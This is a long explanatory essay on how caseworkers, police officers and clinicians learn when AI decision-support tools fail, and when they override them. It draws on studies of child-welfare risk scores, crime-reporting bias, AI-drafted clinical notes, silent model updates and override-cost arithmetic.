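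It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an office. The novices had no supervisor counting their overrides. They also practised in quick succession, whereas a screener may go weeks between two cases with the same lesson. But the low stakes are part of the idea's appeal. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators for the same reason, and a county could run such exercises on old cases with the names removed.

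### Does resembling experts mean being right?

Experienced workers are a reasonable model for novices only if their disagreements with the tool tend to be justified. The experiment was not designed to show that, and a similar pattern of disagreement can't show it either.

For example, suppose that experienced screeners disagree with the tool in 30 cases out of 100, and that a later review can determine which decision was better in each. If the screeners were right in 18 of the 30, a novice who copied them perfectly would make six more good decisions than one who always followed the tool, which was right in the other 12. If the screeners were right in only 12, the novice would make six fewer. The researchers would judge the training equally successful in both situations, because the novice's decisions would match the experienced screeners' perfectly.

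Experienced screeners may well do better than that, as Allegheny's seem to have done when a score was wrong. But people who have worked together for years also come to make the same mistakes. If a whole office underestimates neglect in tidy homes, its novices will learn to override high scores for those homes, and their written reasons will sound thoughtful because they cite details of the case.

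Kawakami and colleagues answer part of this objection well. No perfect measure of the right decision exists, and judging workers by whether the child was later removed would train them to imitate the model's narrow target. But a county could use more than one measure. It could compare novices' decisions with those of experienced staff, and also check whether children in closed cases later turned up in hospital with injuries. Hospital records miss many kinds of harm, but they come from people outside the agency. If experienced screeners kept closing one type of case that ended in injury, trainers would know not to teach that habit to novices.

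### What clinicians want to know first

Researchers have also asked doctors what they would want from an introduction to a new tool. For *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them software that graded prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for each result, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the tool was good and bad at, what its makers had designed it to do best, and what amounted to its point of view. These questions still apply, although the software and the medicine have both changed since.

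The last request makes sense to anyone who works with borderline cases. Two competent pathologists can disagree about the same slide because one tends to give the higher grade when in doubt, and a colleague who knows this can allow for it. If a hospital tells its pathologists that a tool also tends towards the higher grade, they can allow for that from the first day. They could not learn which way the tool's mistakes go from the overall accuracy figures that vendors like to quote.

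Another approach is to use the tool to teach the underlying job. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices learned to diagnose cancer, and distinguishes between AI help during training, during the task, and during both. The reasoning is that training gives learners a first mental model of the disease, which later predictions can add to or challenge. Someone who starts work knowing better what a tumour looks like is better able to question a prediction about one. The novices who trained with AI were more accurate, had a better sense of how reliable their own judgements were, and assessed the AI's advice more critically.

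The result suggests that catching a tool's mistakes depends partly on knowledge of the work itself, which courses about AI can easily miss. A nurse who knows what early sepsis looks like can question an alert even if her hospital has taught her nothing about the software. The result also suggests that novices who learn the disease from a system with a consistent blind spot may acquire the same blind spot, and would then find the system's errors harder to see than someone who had learned from slides and a teacher.

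Trials with practising staff are still rare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. About a third of the studies used a simulated AI. Such studies can show that a kind of practice changes how people treat advice, but they are weaker evidence of how a sergeant with 15 years' service and a queue of reports to approve would respond. Evidence from practising staff is even scarcer in police training than in medicine.

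### The case for telling workers little

Allegheny's administrators kept the details of their model from screeners because they feared that staff would manipulate the score. This argument deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. If a county introduces a score so that similar families receive similar treatment, a screener who adjusts her entries until the score matches her own view undermines that purpose. The manipulation is also hard to detect, because it looks like agreement between the worker and the tool, whereas an override leaves a record that a supervisor can question. If the county later uses those entries to evaluate or retrain the model, it will be relying on false data.

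Secrecy has a cost even if it works, because a worker who doesn't know what went into a score can't combine it properly with what she knows herself. A little arithmetic makes this clear. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so that a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

new odds = odds from the score × the effect of the new fact

Suppose a score corresponds to a 20% risk of removal, and the screener learns that the mother's new partner has a history of violence. If the score already reflects this, the risk is still 20%. If it doesn't, and the new fact doubles the odds, they rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a risk of 33%.

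A screener who doesn't know whether the score includes the partner's history can misjudge the risk in either direction. She may add the history to a score that already includes it, and treat a 20% risk as 33%. Or she may assume the score includes it when it doesn't, and treat a 33% risk as 20%. Critical use, in Kawakami and colleagues' sense, requires some idea of what information the model lacks, because the worker has to weigh the prediction against it.

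Much of this information would do little to help screeners steer scores. A screener can raise a score only by changing something the model uses, so she can't exploit knowing that it leaves out what the caller says about a child's injuries. Nor can she exploit knowing that it predicts removal within two years, or that its scores are least reliable for families new to the county. She could exploit knowing the weight of each item she enters herself, such as the category of an allegation. A county could therefore teach staff what the tool predicts, what it leaves out and where it does badly, without telling them how many points each category is worth.

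The two can't be fully separated, since a list of what a model leaves out gives some clues to what it includes. Staff can also learn a lot by running the tool twice, as some in Allegheny did. A better safeguard may be software that records every rerun and changed entry, so that a supervisor can ask about a family whose allegations grew more serious between the first score and the second. It would also help to let screeners override a score and explain why, without fear that their overrides are being counted, because they would then have less need to manipulate it.

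The case for secrecy is stronger when the inputs are matters of opinion. If an officer must rate how cooperative a suspect was on a scale from 1 to 5, and knows that a 2 leads to detention, a record of changed entries won't show that he chose the number to get or avoid that result. How often workers would do this is an open question. The Allegheny interviews found distrust and guesswork under secrecy, but there was no similar office with an open model for comparison, so they can't show how much steering an open model would have caused.

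### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring employers to train workers on how their AI tools fail. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 wording, required organisations that use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening this duty. Even under the original wording, employers could comply with a general course that didn't cover the mistakes of the particular tool a caseworker uses.

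The duties are more specific for "high-risk" systems, which include many that police forces and benefits offices use, as well as AI in some medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters as much as training, because a caseworker who knows that a score is wrong but is afraid to override it can't oversee the system properly. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

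British and American law puts more weight on whether a human is present than on what that person has learned. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Employers therefore have a reason to make sure that staff do more than click "approve", and it is hard to call someone meaningfully involved if they have no idea when the tool fails. However, the Act does not set out a course of training.

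Some US states regulate police reports written with AI. Since 2025, Utah has required officers to disclose that they used generative AI and certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California has had a similar requirement since January 2026, and also requires departments to keep the AI's first draft. Signing a report makes an officer responsible for its mistakes but doesn't improve his ability to find them. Departments could use the saved drafts to teach that skill. They could compare the drafts with the signed reports to see which errors officers most often corrected or missed, then use real examples to show new recruits where to look.

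## What workers learn from using a tool

Workers who get little training in a tool's mistakes still see its output every day, and this sometimes corrects their false beliefs. The laboratory volunteers who were told that an aid was 90% reliable, when it was right 75% of the time, had lowered their estimates to about the true figure after one day.

They had several advantages over most frontline workers. They could see when the aid had been wrong, it was wrong often, the task stayed the same between sessions, and nobody replaced the aid halfway through. To learn about a sepsis alert in the same way, a nurse has to find out which patients had sepsis, and the alert has to be wrong often enough for her to notice. The patients she learns from must also resemble the ones she treats later, and the software must still work the same way.

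### Outcomes nobody sees

An Allegheny screener who closes a case after a low score often hears no more about the family. If the score was badly wrong, she may find out only when somebody reports the family again, and even then a colleague may take the call. A mistaken high score is easier to discover because an investigator visits the home. Suppose 100 families get low scores and ten of those scores are badly wrong. If the agency investigates only ten of the families, chosen without regard to which scores are wrong, it will find about one mistake. A screener who hears about that one and assumes the other 99 scores were fine will think the tool is badly wrong about 1% of these families, when the true figure is 10%.

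Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people can judge an adviser without finding out whether its advice was right. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. Half the groups saw the correct answer after each conversation and half did not. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

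| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the answers learned to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Those who did not see them showed no clear sign of this in their choices, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. The same happened when the chatbot gave its answer in one line with no discussion, which is closer to what most decision-support tools do. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students' reliance did not change detectably from the first conversation to the last.

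That earlier group had some suspicion of the unreliable chatbot, but they did not act on it. When asked afterwards how often the chatbot had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the reliable version 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0. A caseworker who has used a tool for five years might do better than a student after five short conversations, particularly as the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be persuasive. But more experience will not help her judge the tool if she never learns how her cases turned out.

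### The Colombian police captains

Hearing about only some outcomes can mislead workers more than hearing about none, if those outcomes are unusual. Police learn about crime largely from people who report it. Surveys of victims in Colombia suggest that people report only about 31% of crimes to the police, with 43% reported in Bogotá and 22% in rural areas. A commander who checks a crime forecast against reports will therefore see it confirmed more often in places where people report a larger share of crimes.

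*Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment on whether police officers allow for this. In September 2025, 182 captains of Colombia's national police took part while attending a course in Bogotá. They had served 14 years on average. Captains typically command police stations and decide where patrols go.

In most rounds, the captains saw two invented neighbourhoods, with the number of crimes reported in each and the share of crimes that residents report. They earned money for correctly choosing the neighbourhood with more crime. This takes one division for each neighbourhood:

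estimated crimes = reported crimes ÷ reporting rate

Suppose neighbourhood A has 30 crime reports and neighbourhood B has 60, and people in B report 40% of crimes. B then had 150 crimes. If people in A report 21% of crimes, A had about 143, fewer than B. If they report 19%, A had about 158, more than B, even though it has half as many reports.

When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When it had less crime, they were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had a calculator on the screen, and even those who had answered every question about the instructions correctly made this mistake. In one round, captains saw the number of reports and could choose one more fact. Thirty-six per cent asked for average age, unemployment or social class instead of the reporting rate, though none of these affected the answer.

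Experience with crime data seems to have helped somewhat. Captains whose last job involved using it to plan patrols were 20 percentage points more likely to ask for the reporting rate than captains from administrative jobs. The work may not have caused this difference, because the police do not assign jobs at random and may give patrol planning to people who are already good with data.

In another part of the experiment, when a captain named a city as the one with more crime, its reporting rate rose by 15 percentage points in the next round, much as extra patrols bring more offences to light. The captains were then 36 percentage points more likely to name the same city again than to switch, although the two cities had equal crime on average. When their choice did not affect the reporting rate, they repeated and switched about equally often. Something similar could happen with forecasting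 software if it sends patrols to a street, the officers there record more offences, and the software then seems to have been right. This is an extrapolation, because González and colleagues tested the captains' own predictions and not their trust in such software, but the error in reasoning would be the same.

Some captains also received recommendations from an algorithm that they knew corrected for reporting rates. Those who had neglected reporting rates most in earlier rounds rejected its advice in about 69% of the decisions where the correction mattered. Other captains, equally prone to neglecting reporting rates, received advice from an algorithm that also neglected them, and they rejected it only about 18% of the time. Captains prone to this mistake evidently preferred advice that matched their own reasoning.

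### Agreement in place of outcomes

A worker who can't see outcomes can still compare the tool's output with her own opinion. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) suggests this is one way people come to trust some advisers more than others without feedback: they roughly track how often each adviser agrees with them, and use that to judge how good the adviser is.

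In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied whether Dutch police officers' trust in an AI recommendation depends on its matching what they expect. In May and June 2021, 124 officers read about up to three crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and an imitation AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had asked other officers beforehand which place they would expect. For the cash-machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one, and gave a reason only some of the time. The officers completed 294 exercises and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

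| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The place officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendations more, by a little under 0.4 points on average. Giving a reason had no detectable effect. The odds of following a recommendation were about a quarter higher for each additional point of trust, although an officer who already agreed with the system would probably both trust and follow it.

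Officers in Selten and colleagues' study rated even unexpected recommendations well above 4, the middle of the scale, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The exercise never revealed where the suspects had gone, so it can't show whether the officers' trust was misplaced. It is sensible to trust a single recommendation more when it fits what one knows about robbers and motorways, but this becomes a problem if officers later remember the agreement as proof that the system works.

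*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore where software had been sorting chest X-rays into normal and abnormal since January 2025. The doctors' confidence grew when the software's output matched their own reading or the radiologist's. One found it "largely credible" because it "correlates with what we expect".

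A match with the radiologist is much better evidence than a match with the doctor's own reading, because a radiologist specializes in reading these images. The clinic's radiologists reported on every X-ray, so the clinic had something close to *outcome feedback*, which means learning afterwards whether the tool's output was right. But when the software called an X-ray normal, the doctor could send the patient home, and the radiologist's report followed by the next day. A vetting doctor read that report, so the doctor who had seen the patient would not necessarily hear about a mistake.

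Several doctors thought the software flagged too many X-rays. In local tests, it had caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones. Over ten weeks in 2025, it flagged 410 of the clinic's 587 X-rays, or 70%. If it was performing as it had in the tests, about 64% of the X-rays were abnormal and about 60 of the 410 flags were false alarms. If only 40% were abnormal and it still caught 93% of them, about 190 of the flags were false alarms. The doctors' impression fits either case, and the clinic could tell which was true only by counting how often the radiologists disagreed with the software.

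### How little agreement reveals

Some arithmetic shows why a worker's own opinion is a poor yardstick. Suppose a tool answers yes or no and so does the worker. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If *w* is the share of cases the worker gets right, *t* is the share the tool gets right, and their mistakes are independent, then:

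share of cases in which they agree = (*w* × *t*) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *t*)

If a worker is right 80% of the time and her tool is right 90% of the time, they will agree in 74% of cases (0.72 both right + 0.02 both wrong). If the tool is right only 70% of the time, they will agree in 62% of cases (0.56 + 0.06). The second tool makes three times as many mistakes, but she would notice only that it disagrees with her somewhat more often. To tell the two tools apart with 95% confidence from agreement alone, she would need to keep count over about 160 cases, which few people do.

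A less accurate worker learns even less from agreeing with a tool. Someone who is right 60% of the time would agree with the better tool in 58% of cases and with the worse one in 54%. Someone who only guesses would agree with any tool half the time. New staff, who most need to know whether they can rely on a tool, are therefore the least able to judge it by how often they agree with it.

The calculation also assumes that the worker and the tool make mistakes independently, which they may not if the developers trained the tool on past decisions by people like her. Suppose the 70% tool makes every mistake she makes, plus another ten in every 100 cases. It then agrees with her in 90 of 100 cases, compared with 74 for the better tool. She would prefer the worse tool, even though it would never correct one of her mistakes.

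She can learn more from cases in which she is almost certain of the answer. If she is right 98% of the time in those, she will agree with the 90% tool in 88% of them and with the 70% tool in 69%. The students who talked to the chatbot without feedback did something like this. At the start, when they had little other evidence to judge it by, the chatbot's correct answers to questions they felt confident about persuaded them more often than its wrong ones did. But a tool's performance on cases that a worker finds easy may be a poor guide to its performance on the difficult ones, where she would most like help.

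### Mistakes too rare to notice

Even a worker who hears about every outcome can't learn much about rare mistakes. As with a squad's AI-written reports, after 100 cases without an error she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. A tool that is wrong once in 50 cases would still make no errors in 100 cases about 13% of the time. If the tool is wrong once in 100 cases, she needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, or 598 if she recognises only half the mistakes.

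Few workers see that many cases quickly. The Metropolitan Police's published figures for live facial recognition show ten false alerts in 2,077. At that rate, an officer would have to attend about 620 alerts to have a 95% chance of encountering a false one. In the Singapore clinic, the software called 177 X-rays normal in ten weeks. About 9% of its "normal" results had been wrong in the local tests, which would mean about 15 mistakes among the 177. Thirty-one doctors at the clinic had used the software, so at least half of them probably had no such mistake among their own patients and could honestly have reported that it had never let them down.

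Mistakes that cluster in one kind of case take even longer to notice. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases involving newborn babies and never wrong otherwise, and newborns make up 2% of a worker's cases. The tool is then wrong in one of every 500 cases she handles, and she needs about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of encountering a mistake. By then she will accurately remember the tool working many times, almost always with older children. If she moves to a unit that deals mainly with newborns, that memory will mislead her. Workers can also make the opposite mistake and judge a tool by one striking failure.

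### Learning to check AI notes

Software that drafts clinical notes is one of the easier tools to learn about, because the clinician was in the room and can check the draft against her memory without waiting for an outcome. Mistakes are also fairly common. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found invented content in about 1.5% of sentences in notes written by language models. At that rate, a 40-sentence note would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one invention.

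Their own study followed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who first tried such software in March 2025, with people trained to play patients. After a single session, the psychiatrists had beliefs about how it failed. One had seen it invent clinical findings, such as a "euphoric" mood in a patient who was not euphoric. Another realised that the software received only audio and began describing visible behaviour aloud, telling a patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting". This psychiatrist was right about the tool's input, whereas Allegheny's screeners spent years guessing before they came close to understanding what went into theirs.

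One psychiatrist was glad that the software made visible mistakes, because after 10 or 20 perfect sessions people would start to rely on it too much. Even software that made a serious mistake in one note out of 20 would produce 20 notes in a row without one about 36% of the time.

Clinicians can miss a mistake in the draft even when they were in the room. One psychiatrist asked whether a patient could hear any voices, and the draft recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist admired how the software had put this into professional language. Bokhari and colleagues note that such wording can suggest a more specific assessment than the clinician carried out. A clinician who sees the wording as a strength of the software will not learn to check for this problem.

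The Dubai session also differed from ordinary practice because the room was quiet and no relatives were present. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians in California who used similar software with real patients, 27 of them for more than 50 visits. They had learned about mistakes that the Dubai session would not have revealed. When a patient's spouse was present, the draft could attribute one person's history to the other, and in one case it recorded the spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. When a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy, the software included that in the note too.

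These clinicians had also learned how their own words affected the draft. One had found that the software recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said explicitly that tests were "to confirm" it. Others checked for symptoms that the patient had denied, which the software tended to leave out. A participant who worked in psychiatry found its drafts of the assessment and treatment plan "severely lacking", because so much of the work is inferring what patients mean from what they say.

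The interviews show which mistakes clinicians catch, but not how many they miss. An omission is harder to notice than an invention because nothing on the page looks wrong. Ridiculous mistakes are the easiest to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a clinic that writes its notes in Dutch, describes software that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. Hardly anyone would sign a note with an error that obvious, just as hardly anyone would sign the Utah police report with the frog in it. But doctors who keep catching such errors may come to think that they catch every error.

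Correcting a tool can also lead people to underrate it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports experiments in which people corrected a system's output. When the task had an objectively right answer, correcting the system lowered their trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not it improved in response. A clinician who corrects drafts all day may similarly fail to notice that a new version needs fewer corrections.

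### When the tool changes

An update to a tool can make everything a worker has learned about it out of date. Allegheny's screeners were still attributing high scores to welfare records that the county had removed from the model in 2018. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update can cause trouble even if it makes the tool more accurate.

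In one hypothetical example, a doctor uses software to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

Suppose a clinician uses software that makes predictions about her 1,000 patients. The old version was wrong about 50 of them, all younger, and she caught every mistake because she had learned to check its predictions for younger patients. The new version is wrong about only 20, but they are all elderly, and she doesn't check its predictions for elderly patients. She now makes 20 mistakes, up from none, even though the software makes fewer than before.

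Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which online workers sorted objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI system. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, but this earned nothing. At first the advice was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted it would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn when it was wrong, for example whenever the object was both blue and square.

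Halfway through the 150 rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the system now made only some of its old mistakes, such as those on small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, it began to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right. Those players did worse than people whose system had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The players saw the result of every decision, but a screener who rarely hears what happened to a family might never learn a tool's new weaknesses.

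The researchers also proposed a way for developers to measure the problem before releasing an update:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model better overall, but compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. At 40%, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, so these figures probably exaggerate the usual disruption. But a high compatibility score does not rule out harm. In the 1,000-patient example, compatibility is about 98% (930 ÷ 950), and the update is still bad for the doctor because all the new mistakes are in the kinds of cases she has stopped checking.

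Generative tools make this harder to manage because they often depend on another company's model, which that company can change without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that provide such models. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. Five of the nine companies documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version, but a social worker using a transcription tool gets a fixed version only if the tool's vendor has chosen that option.

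Users cannot reliably anticipate how a new version of a tool will change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how older and newer versions of language models marked the same essays. In all five comparisons the newer version was more severe or more lenient than its predecessor, with no consistent pattern even among models from one company. A worker who had learned to add a little to a harsh model's scores might, after an update, be adding to scores that were already generous. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that updates can also make a model worse in individual cases while its average improves. Users sometimes notice a change at once. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that their usual ways of phrasing requests no longer worked as well. Smaller changes, such as a risk score becoming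 slightly worse for one group of families, are much harder to notice.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that telling workers about every change would bury the important changes among trivial ones, and that a doctor in the middle of emergency care has no time to read technical notes. Stopping updates would not work either, because patients and working practices change and an old model gradually fits them less well. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system, but smaller changes that the law permits can still affect how a worker ought to read the output. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance, so that staff hear about a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should use the tool. The doctor with the readmission software would then need to hear that it now makes its mistakes on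 elderly patients, which would be far more useful to her than hearing that its accuracy had risen to 98%.

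## Overriding a tool: what it is and what drives it

Suppose software classifies a chest X-ray as normal, but a doctor who has read that result orders another scan because the patient has been coughing for two months. This is an override, whether or not the second scan shows a problem, because she saw the output and decided against it.

Workers can also avoid a tool's influence in other ways. They can ignore it, like a judge who never looks at the part of a form where a risk recommendation appears. They can work around it, like a screener who changes the category of an allegation until she gets the score she wants. Or they can edit its output, like an officer who rewrites three sentences of an AI-written report, overriding the draft in those places and following it everywhere else.

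Records of decisions often don't show whether a worker who disagreed with a tool had ignored it or checked its output closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that had introduced software to find pulmonary embolisms, or blood clots in the lung arteries. The software displays an orange alert when it finds a clot, and the researchers could see how often each radiologist moved the cursor over these alerts. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the clots the software flagged. Agreement was 91% among those who hovered over 26% of alerts, and 81% among those who hovered over 45%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who seldom hovered were bypassing the software and that those who hovered often were checking its findings closely. That is plausible,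 although a radiologist can read an alert without moving the cursor over it.

### The four outcomes

An output can be right or wrong, and a worker can follow it or override it.

| | Worker follows the output | Worker overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Good decision | Worker adds a mistake |
| Output is wrong | Tool's mistake stands | Worker corrects the mistake |

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* divides automation bias into commission errors, in which workers act on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the tool flagged nothing.

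An override rate does not show which of these outcomes occurred. Suppose two nurses each receive 100 alerts, 20 of them wrong, and each overrides 20 alerts. The first overrides 18 wrong alerts and two right ones, so she makes four mistakes. The second overrides four wrong alerts and 16 right ones, so she makes 32. She would have made only 20 mistakes if she had followed every alert.

Override rates in real work are hard to interpret. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have developed automation bias.

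To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how many flags were false. Earlier research on similar software found an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If this software performed equally well, and 15% of the scanned patients had a clot (an invented figure), about 47% of its flags would be wrong. The radiologists rejected only 12% of flags, so they would have accepted most of the false alarms. If instead only 12% of flags were wrong, the radiologists would have rejected about as many flags as they should have, though some of those might have been correct.

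Later scans offer a little evidence about whether radiologists were right to override the software. Some patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice had another scan within 30 days, and in 54% of those scans the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan within that time, and they were probably not typical.

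### When a worker should override

A worker deciding whether to override has to consider how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong in this case, she should override when:

*p* × cost of following a wrong output > (1 − *p*) × cost of rejecting a right one

This gives a threshold for *p*:

threshold = cost of rejecting a right output ÷ (cost of rejecting a right output + cost of following a wrong one)

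If following a wrong output does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the worker should override any output whose chance of being wrong is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The worker should then override an output that has a 25% chance of being wrong, even though it is probably right.

| Cost of following a wrong output, compared with rejecting a right one | Override when the chance of error is above |
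|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| The same | 50% |
| Four times | 20% |
| Nine times | 10% |

Dismissing a true sepsis alert is usually worse than following a false one. Following a false alert may take a nurse 15 minutes, while dismissing a true one may delay urgent treatment. If dismissing a true alert is 20 times as harmful, she should override only when the chance of a false alarm is above 95%. A nurse who dismisses an alert only because she knows that about 85% of them are false has an accurate belief about the tool but makes the wrong decision.

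A single case can't show that a risk score was wrong, because the score is a probability. In the Colorado field experiment described in *Better Together?*, the highest score, 20, corresponded to a 48% chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Slightly more than half of the children with that score would therefore stay at home even if the model were perfectly accurate. A screener follows or overrides the action that the score seems to call for, usually an investigation, so *p* for a risk score is the chance that this action is a mistake.

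Nobody at a hotline does this calculation for each call, and few people would agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Workers can also often check further before deciding, which is sensible when checking takes little effort. The rule is still useful because it separates beliefs about the tool, which affect *p*, from judgments about how bad each mistake would be.

### Do better beliefs give better overrides?

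The case for teaching workers about their tools rests on four premises:

1. Workers can learn when a tool tends to be wrong.
2. This knowledge helps them judge how likely a particular output is to be wrong.
3. They combine that judgement correctly with what they know about the case.
4. They act on the result, giving proper weight to the people it affects.

If all four are true, more accurate beliefs about the tool should lead to better overrides. But those beliefs may make little difference if workers can't combine the information, or if they follow an output they know is wrong.

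### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

A fault in Allegheny County's tool created an accidental test of how screeners respond to wrong scores. After the county introduced the tool, some database queries returned zeros, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares screeners' decisions up to December 2017 with both the score they saw and the one the model should have produced.

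Screeners often made the decision that suited the correct score, even when the tool displayed a wrong one. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the screen displayed a message that investigation was mandatory, they investigated 66% of families overall, but 57% when the message was an error. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

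The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reasons. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners did respond to the tool, though a similar pattern could have appeared if they had ignored its scores altogether. Among families whose correct score was high enough to make investigation mandatory, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

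This is good evidence that workers can catch a tool's mistakes, but not that they did so by understanding the tool, about which they knew very little. Besides what callers told them, they had access to the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. It also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have produced, so a score it counts as correct could still have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

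### The Colorado experiment

*Better Together?* looks at what happened to the children. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five child-protection workers in a large Colorado county met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see a risk score for some of the families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams' notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

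An agency's own records are a poor measure of whether its decisions protected children, because they leave out harm that nobody reported. The researchers therefore used statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that previous research had linked to maltreatment. In the table, the *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

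| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

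All six changes are reductions, but none is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Combined into one index of harm, they amount to a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. They also found that far fewer children were in the worst 1% for harm when teams had the score, although they had not planned that comparison in advance.

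One check makes the result more believable. For 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, workers tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the children assigned to the group without scores.

Teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so they did not get these results by obeying it. The notes suggest that the score saved them some effort in piecing together a family's history and left more attention for what had changed at home. The researchers also estimate that teams using the score did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate high-scoring families, though the trial did not test such a rule. An agency that monitored only how often its teams acted on high scores would have seen almost no change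 and could have concluded that the tool was useless.

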